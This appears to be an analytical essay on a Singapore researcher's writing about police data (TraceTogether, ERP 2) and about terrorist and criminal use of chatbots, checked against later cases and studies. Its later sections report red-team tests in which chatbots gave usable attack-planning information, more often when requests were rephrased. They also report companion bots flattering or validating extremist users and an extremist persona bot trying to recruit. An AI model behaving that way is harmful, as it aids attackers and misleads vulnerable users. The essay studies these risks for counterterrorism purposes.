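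Faizal defended police access to data in the title of his *TODAY* article, *Why Data, Including Those From TraceTogether, Is Vital in Policing*. But he also wrote that the TraceTogether episode showed that agencies need to coordinate policy better and consider the effect on communication and trust, according to RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021). His colleague Teo Yi-Ling said citizens felt they had been "baited and switched", in remarks recorded by RSIS (2021).

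Later that month he and Teo wrote about the dispute in *The Diplomat*. According to the magazine's summary, the controversy showed the need to "renegotiate" Singapore's social contract on data privacy. They also discussed what a decline in trust would mean for Smart Nation, according to RSIS's *Someone to Watch Over Me* (2021). The *Diplomat* article is compatible with the earlier one, since someone can think that the police need the data and that the public should have had a say. It goes further than *Security Drones*, where he had asked the state to inform and convince people, because both sides have to agree to a renegotiation.

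On 2 February Parliament passed a law restricting police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious offence. Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the earlier error, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021).

The police had asked for the data only once, for a murder in May 2020, according to a speech on the Ministry of Home Affairs website (2021). They learned nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. That one request is poor support for the word "vital" in Faizal's title, though it does not show that the data could never help. The ministry gave the hypothetical case of a terrorist attack in which officers had to find accomplices quickly. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, asked in the debate whether the data was vital at all for solving the seven categories of crime.

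People also did not abandon the system in large numbers, as citizens might have in Faizal and Haciyakupoglu's scenario. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined, according to the news site Mothership (2021). These figures do not count people who stayed registered but left the token at home, and some users told *TODAY* that they would use the system less.

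### Who checks the police?

Faizal treated community partnership as essential to police technology. Partnership lets residents raise concerns but gives them no independent body to complain to. Teo and Manoj Harjani, another RSIS researcher, described this gap in *Smart Nation: Privacy Protection and Public Trust*, an RSIS commentary published on the day of the debate. They wrote that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act binds businesses but not the government, and that the constitution does not guarantee privacy.

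They were more troubled by how easily the government had lifted the original limits on the data than by police access to it. They wanted a clear definition of privacy, public principles for official decisions about personal data, and an ombudsman for the ethical use of technology, with audits open to the public. An ombudsman would be a stronger check than anything in Faizal's 2016 and 2017 commentaries, because residents would not have to rely on the police to report their own mistakes.

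The government replied that other laws and internal controls already restrain officials. Balakrishnan said that the police could also demand bank and phone records, and that it would be unreasonable to bar them from some kinds of data in very serious cases. The Ministry of Home Affairs explained that, under the 2021 law, an officer of at least inspector rank must make the request and the Criminal Investigation Department must approve it. The police would encrypt the data and log who had seen it, and an official who used it for a lesser offence would be committing a crime. The ministry told members who cited Australia's approach that every country is different and that Singapore's choices had made it safe.

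These are real limits, and the criminal penalty is stronger than anything Faizal had asked for, but the government does most of the checking itself. A court would examine the use of the data if prosecutors relied on it at trial. Someone the police investigated but never charged might not learn that the police had used the data.

The same question has now come up with cars. From January 2027, the authorities expect to use data from the country's new road-pricing units to prevent, detect and solve crimes, according to Loi (2026) in *From January 2027, data from ERP 2 on-board units can be used*. The units locate vehicles by satellite, so they can reveal movements that TraceTogether did not record. Every Singapore-registered vehicle on the road must have one from 1 January 2027.

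This time the government announced police access before the units became compulsory, which suggests it learned something from 2021. Goh Pei Ming, Senior Minister of State for Home Affairs, told Parliament in November 2026 that the data would have the same legal and data safeguards as the Home Team's other sources. The police will keep it only as long as an investigation or court case requires.

The stated purpose is wider than the seven categories of serious offence in the TraceTogether law, and includes crime prevention, which Faizal and Haciyakupoglu asked about in 2020. The safeguards Goh described cover access, use and retention. A driver would not learn from them how often software had wrongly linked harmless journeys to a crime, or whether it made that mistake more often in some neighbourhoods than in others.

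## How did he expect terrorists and criminals to use AI, and was he right?

In 2017 Faizal expected extremists to build chatbots that would befriend people and recruit them. He was right that chatbots would become a problem for counterterrorism, and that their companionship would be part of the danger. But few extremists seem to have built their own. In most cases known by 2026, people planning violence had asked ordinary commercial chatbots for help.

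### The robot recruiter

Faizal wrote *Chatbots: Friend or Fiend?* (2017) with V S Suguna, a colleague at CENS. The Islamic State (ISIS) was about to lose its territory, and the two were thinking about what would come next. Extremists had already moved from websites to social media and then to messaging apps, so chatbots looked like the next step.

They started from the human need for belonging, acceptance and friendship. A chatbot can offer something like friendship anywhere, at any hour, and they thought young people who had grown up online would take to it most easily. An extremist could load a bot with basic narratives and replies aimed at people with grievances who were looking for answers and support. Criminals could use the same rapport for phishing and other scams. If the police detained a human recruiter, bots could "support or even supplant" him.

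They had little evidence for this in 2017. Their working examples included a teaching assistant at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a Singapore government bot that answered public queries, but neither was used to recruit people to a cause. Their precedent for political persuasion was the reported use of pro-Trump Twitter bots in 2016, which posted slogans to a crowd rather than trying to win one person's trust.

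They also cited Tay, the Microsoft chatbot whose racist rants Faizal had already mentioned in his commentary on police analysts. They concluded from it that AI can teach itself, through online conversations, to spread radical propaganda. Tay shows that a bot that learns from strangers can pick up their worst views against its maker's wishes, but not that it persuaded anyone or could keep up a relationship. A bot that posts slogans in public is also much easier to notice and switch off than one that has long private conversations with a single person.

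### What to do about a malicious bot

Faizal and Suguna recommended that security agencies work with communities and the technology industry to find and contain bots that were malicious by design or had gone rogue, including by using other chatbots to counter their propaganda. A counter-bot could answer propaganda on a public page, but it couldn't join a private chat between a teenager and an extremist bot, so the teenager would have to seek it out.

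They also wanted internet safety lessons to cover chatbots, so that people could recognise malicious ones and avoid them. That could protect someone a bot was deceiving, but it would do little for someone who already supported ISIS and went looking for an ISIS bot.

Their last recommendation was a framework for deciding when to remove a bot and when to leave it online so that agencies could learn about its makers and sponsors. They wrote that a bot should be removed once it crossed "a certain threat threshold", but did not say what the threshold should be.

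But the bot keeps reaching people while the agency watches. Police face a similar choice with a human recruiter, but a bot can hold many conversations at once. A usable rule would need a time limit and some count of the people the bot was reaching, with extra weight for children. The agency would also need to identify and help those people, which would probably require reading their conversations. That brings back the privacy problem Faizal raised about other kinds of surveillance.

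### What AI did in the Singapore cases

Singapore's Internal Security Department has described three teenagers whose radicalisation or planning involved a chatbot. It dealt with all three under the Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial, so no court has tested its accounts.

The case of a 15-year-old girl is the closest to the forecast. According to the Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Orders under Internal Security Act* (2025), she came across ISIS propaganda in June 2023, and it convinced her within weeks. She wanted to marry an ISIS fighter and learned that she first had to pledge allegiance to the group. In July 2023 she made the pledge to "an ISIS chatbot", and from then on she saw herself as a member.

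RSIS's *Singapore*, a review of the country's terrorist threat in 2025, treats her pledge as a sign of the growing use of AI in radicalisation. That reading is a little too strong, because by the department's account propaganda had won her over before she used the bot, which only received her pledge. She turned to people for company, and had at least eight short online romances with ISIS supporters overseas. The department did not say who had made the bot, so it could have been a recruiter's tool or a stranger's joke.

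The second teenager, a 17-year-old ISIS supporter, used a chatbot to generate his pledge of allegiance and his attack manifesto, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Risk of self-radicalisation among vulnerable individuals* (2026). He had planned to stab non-Muslim men near a community centre, and was less than a month from doing so when the department arrested him. Foreign preachers and pro-ISIS material online had radicalised him, and he meant to use a kitchen knife or a pair of scissors, so he could have carried out the attack without AI.

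The third, also 17, was a far-right extremist who wanted to shoot Muslims at mosques. He used a chatbot to search for instructions on making ammunition and 3D-printing firearms. An online contact who claimed to be a gun maker had also suggested 3D printing, so the chatbot served much the same purpose as the contact. He dropped the idea because of the cost and technical difficulty. The department detained him in March 2025, before he had obtained a gun.

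That July the Internal Security Department's *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2025* (2025) named four ways terrorists could use AI: producing and translating propaganda, making convincing fake media, personalising recruitment messages at scale, and planning attacks. But The Week's *Singapore warns of elevated terror threat amid rising extremist ideologies* (2025) reported that the department had seen no indication of AI being used in any attack plot in Singapore. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the boy who used AI to look up ammunition for his attack. Perhaps the department meant that he never used what he found.

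A year later the department announced that it had detained three more youths, aged 14, 15 and 19. *Issuance of Orders of Detention under the Internal Security Act* (2026) describes extremist videos, violent games and online searches for bomb-making information, but no use of a chatbot. The youths may still have used one. The department's first account of the knife plot, *Issuance of Order of Detention under the Internal Security Act* (2024), said the boy had "crafted" his pledge and declaration, and the chatbot's part in them became public only later.

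In about a decade to July 2026, the department dealt with 23 youths under the Act and publicly linked at least three of them to a chatbot. Several of the other cases date from before such tools were widely available. The numbers are too small to show a trend, and none of the three accounts describes a chatbot turning someone into an extremist.

### Bots built to recruit

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, gave a warning in July 2025 much like the one from Singapore eight years earlier. He wrote that terrorist chatbots "could provide a new radicalisation dynamic" (quoted in Allen, 2025, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*). Hall had tried Character.ai, an app where users create AI personas and talk to them. One persona, which its creator had described as a senior ISIS commander, tried to recruit him. He also made a short-lived Osama bin Laden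 persona, which readily professed extremist beliefs.

The experiment shows that such a bot takes little skill to make, but not that it can recruit anyone. Hall was in no danger of joining ISIS, and whoever made the commander bot seems to have meant it as satire or provocation. Allen, who studies far-right extremism, concluded that terrorist chatbots were still "more a spectre than a reality".

Criminals have adopted AI faster than terrorists, so Faizal and Suguna's forecast has held up better for crime than for terrorism. Allen lists WormGPT and FraudGPT among the chatbots that have emerged for fraudsters and hackers. A man in Massachusetts also made three explicit chatbots that impersonated a woman he was stalking and told strangers where to find her, so a terrorist group could do the same.

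A terrorist group may have less reason to use a bot, because someone has to find the bot and start talking to it, while a human recruiter can make the first approach. AI agents could change that. Yeo (2026), in *When AI Agents Recruit*, argues that the next major challenge may come from these agents, which can plan, use digital tools, remember context and coordinate other agents over a long task. An agent that picked out vulnerable people and wrote to them first would be much closer to the recruiter Faizal and Suguna imagined than the persona Hall met was.

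The best evidence so far on a bot with extremist leanings comes from tests of Arya, which belongs to the far-right social media platform Gab. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested it alongside nine other chatbots and companion apps for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They sent prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, in conversations that simulated a user moving from first exposure towards harmful action, and rated about 1,800 responses for risk.

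Arya gave high-risk responses 90% of the time (162 of 180), compared with about one in 30 for mainstream systems. The makers' choices therefore mattered far more than what the user typed, which supports Faizal and Suguna's worry about bots that are malicious by design. But Gab, the company behind Arya, offers the chatbot openly, so there is no hidden operator to trace. The study also did not test jihadist recruitment as a separate theme or measure whether any real users changed their minds.

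### When the friend is an ordinary chatbot

Jaswant Singh Chail tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, when he was 19. He had spent several weeks talking to Sarai, his chatbot companion on the app Replika, and it allegedly indulged his fantasy of being an assassin from *Star Wars*. As of December 2025, Allen knew of no other confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped to radicalise someone towards political violence, although a case in the French courts suggested there might be another.

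Chail's case supports half of the 2017 argument. He found company in a chatbot, Sarai, which encouraged him, but there is no sign that an extremist had scripted its replies. He also had mental health problems, so it is hard to say how much difference Sarai made.

Dukić and colleagues found some evidence of a wider problem of this kind. Among mainstream systems, companion apps carried more risk than general-purpose chatbots because they were more likely to offer uncritical or emotional validation. The average risk score of mainstream systems also rose during a conversation, from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. High-risk responses more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than called for violence. This is a subtler version of what Faizal and Suguna feared from Tay, since the bot agrees with one user instead of picking up slogans from many.

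Teaching people that a chatbot's agreement is poor evidence that they are right would be more useful than teaching them to spot malicious bots. The latter would not have helped Chail much, because Sarai was a commercial product that was pleasant to him.

### Ordinary chatbots as assistants to attackers

Faizal and Suguna wrote about bots that victimise or recruit people, but said little about bots that help someone who has already decided to attack. Most of the later evidence concerns this second use. Allen lists cases from 2025 in Singapore, Israel, Finland and the United States in which attackers or would-be attackers used AI while planning.

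Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorist activity online, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 AI models. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a Deutsche Welle article, 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, and presenting the same requests differently raised the share to 42%. The 32% is a share of requests, so it doesn't show that about a third of chatbots might help, as the article's introduction says. The models may have differed widely.

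That is a high failure rate for a safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous a user becomes, because much of the same information is elsewhere on the internet. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, conceded that a determined person would find most of it eventually, but argued that the models make the search faster and easier. He worried more about the conversation itself, because it gives an attacker something like a coach.

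Rueben Dass, a researcher at RSIS, told Deutsche Welle that lone attackers now turn to AI for some of the support that ISIS's "virtual planners" once provided. These planners were people in conflict zones who used social media to encourage and guide attackers elsewhere. Dass would not say that AI had replaced them. He expected more attacks to involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks or more successful ones. So chatbots have begun to "support" human extremists, as Faizal and Suguna predicted in 2017, but there is much less evidence that they "supplant" them.

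Organised groups use the commercial products too. Boko Haram members in Nigeria told Cambridge University researchers that the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks and improve its security. Researchers at Moonshot, which works against online threats, saw extremists sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, probably because the commercial assistant is more capable than one they could build.

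The 2017 remedies need adjusting for this kind of misuse. No agency will take down a chatbot with millions of lawful users because a few of them are planning attacks, so the decision to watch or intervene has to be made for individual accounts. The company that runs the chatbot will usually see the warning signs before the police do, so Faizal and Suguna's advice to work with industry looks better now than when they gave it, though it leaves open when a company should report a customer. Dukić and colleagues want clear procedures for reporting the most serious cases, and ways to refer people for help before they pose an imminent threat.

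According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, the amended Broadcasting Act and the Online Criminal Harms Act let the government block or remove extremist content, including content made by AI. But the ministry admits that it cannot find all such content, and a chatbot's reply to one user may never appear on a page that officials could block. The government also teaches students about online risks and works with religious counsellors and digital content creators. In the July 2026 cases, acquaintances reported the 19-year-old and someone at school reported the 14-year-old, which fits Faizal's long-standing view that people are the most important sensors.

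### Cars, boats, homes and faked faces

Faizal also warned about a wide range of machines. In June 2016 he wrote about driverless vehicles, and his subtitle proposed treating new technologies as sources of solutions as well as threats. The lorry used in the Nice attack the next month had a human driver. Allen's list includes the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. The attacker used AI for planning, which is a different danger from a car that drives itself to a target.

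In December 2017, Suguna and Faizal (2017) warned in *Rogue Aquatic Drones* that terrorists, who had reportedly adapted aerial drones for attacks and surveillance, might do the same with drones that travel in water, which would matter to a coastal city such as Singapore. They argued that as these drones became ordinary commercial goods, buyers could get around the trade rules that restrict technology with military uses. The general point about adapting drones has held up, and researchers believe that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify its drones, though this is not evidence of an underwater threat to Singapore.

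His 2021 book chapter on smart homes dealt with rogue AI and robots in the home, where people are least likely to expect a security problem. He and Suguna had already predicted in 2017 that people would come to control their home devices through chatbots. A chatbot that a resident trusted could then operate those devices as well as talk, although none of the Singapore cases involved a household device.

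Two of his less prominent articles match later cases more closely. RSIS lists a 2018 article on terrorists who use online gaming platforms and a January 2021 article on laws against 3D-printed guns. The 14-year-old whom Singapore detained in 2026 first became curious about mass shooters through Roblox games that recreated real school shootings. The boy who planned to attack mosques considered 3D-printing a gun three years after Faizal's article. Many people in the field shared these concerns, so the articles show good attention to current threats more than unusual foresight.

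Terrorists were already experimenting with fake media by 2024, when Faizal and Benjamin Ang wrote about deepfakes. Deepfakes are images, video or audio that AI has made or altered to look or sound real. In *The Use of AI in Terrorism*, which RSIS published that August, their colleague Asha Hemrajani described propaganda posters from an al-Qaeda-linked media organisation that appeared to use them. She also cited a study of 286 pieces of AI-made or AI-enhanced content from pro-ISIS accounts, in which flags and guns were the most common images. Some users had blurred the flag or covered it with a sticker to get past the platforms' filters. Most of this was familiar propaganda made more cheaply, and it could be useful without fooling anyone.

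Hemrajani also warned that terrorists could use deepfakes to pass banks' video identity checks, and then open accounts and move money. This is closer to ordinary fraud, and banks would have reason to guard against it even if no terrorist tried it.

### What he asks of Southeast Asia

Faizal and Ang's September 2024 commentary called for closer cooperation within ASEAN against influence operations that use AI. His later papers argue that ASEAN countries should also cooperate on cybersecurity and the use of AI by armed forces, through the regular meetings of their defence ministers. These proposals follow from his 2017 support for sharing information through Interpol, since a fake video or a chatbot can reach several countries at once.

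Cooperation is harder when the members are in conflict with each other. Faizal wrote about cyber clashes between Cambodia and Thailand in July 2025, and about restraint in the "digital information battlefield" of their border conflict in January 2026. Two governments that suspect each other of running influence operations are unlikely to share what they know about such operations. They may find it easier to work together against ISIS, an enemy of both.

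Police training is another modest place to start, since briefings don't require governments to exchange secrets. In July 2025 a researcher from SEARCCT (2025), Malaysia's regional centre for counterterrorism, lectured at the Royal Malaysian Police College on how terrorist groups misuse deepfakes and chatbots.

In Indonesia, practice has lagged far behind the recommendations. For *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Countering Online Radicalisation in Indonesia*, Mutiara (2025) interviewed 15 people from law enforcement, universities, civil society and AI start-ups. Most thought AI could help, for example by monitoring social media for posts that endorse violence. But she found that the national counterterrorism agency had not used AI to its full potential, partly because it lacked people who could interpret the results. Private companies often did the work instead. There was also a dispute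 over whether AI-assisted monitoring violated the country's 2022 data protection law.

Mutiara proposed a national AI centre for public security and a language model trained on Indonesian languages and local metaphors, which she expected to produce fewer false alerts. She also suggested chatbots that would detect signs of radicalisation and direct people to educational material or support. Faizal and Suguna had recommended a similar counter-bot in 2017, and the idea was still a proposal eight years later.

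A government may not need to build a counter-bot from scratch. Dukić and colleagues found that Claude, a general-purpose chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, was the only one of the ten systems that consistently calmed conversations down while recognising the wider path towards radicalisation. The main weakness of a counter-bot is that a teenager drifting towards extremism is unlikely to seek out a chatbot run by a counterterrorism agency. An assistant that people already use for other things avoids this problem.

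Even a good chatbot would address only part of the problem in Indonesia, where Mutiara says radicalisation happens mainly offline. In Singapore, all 17 youths the Internal Security Department had dealt with by April 2025 had radicalised themselves online. A regional programme based on Singapore's experience could therefore spend too much on monitoring the internet and too little on the schools, families and religious groups where Indonesian recruiters meet people face to face.
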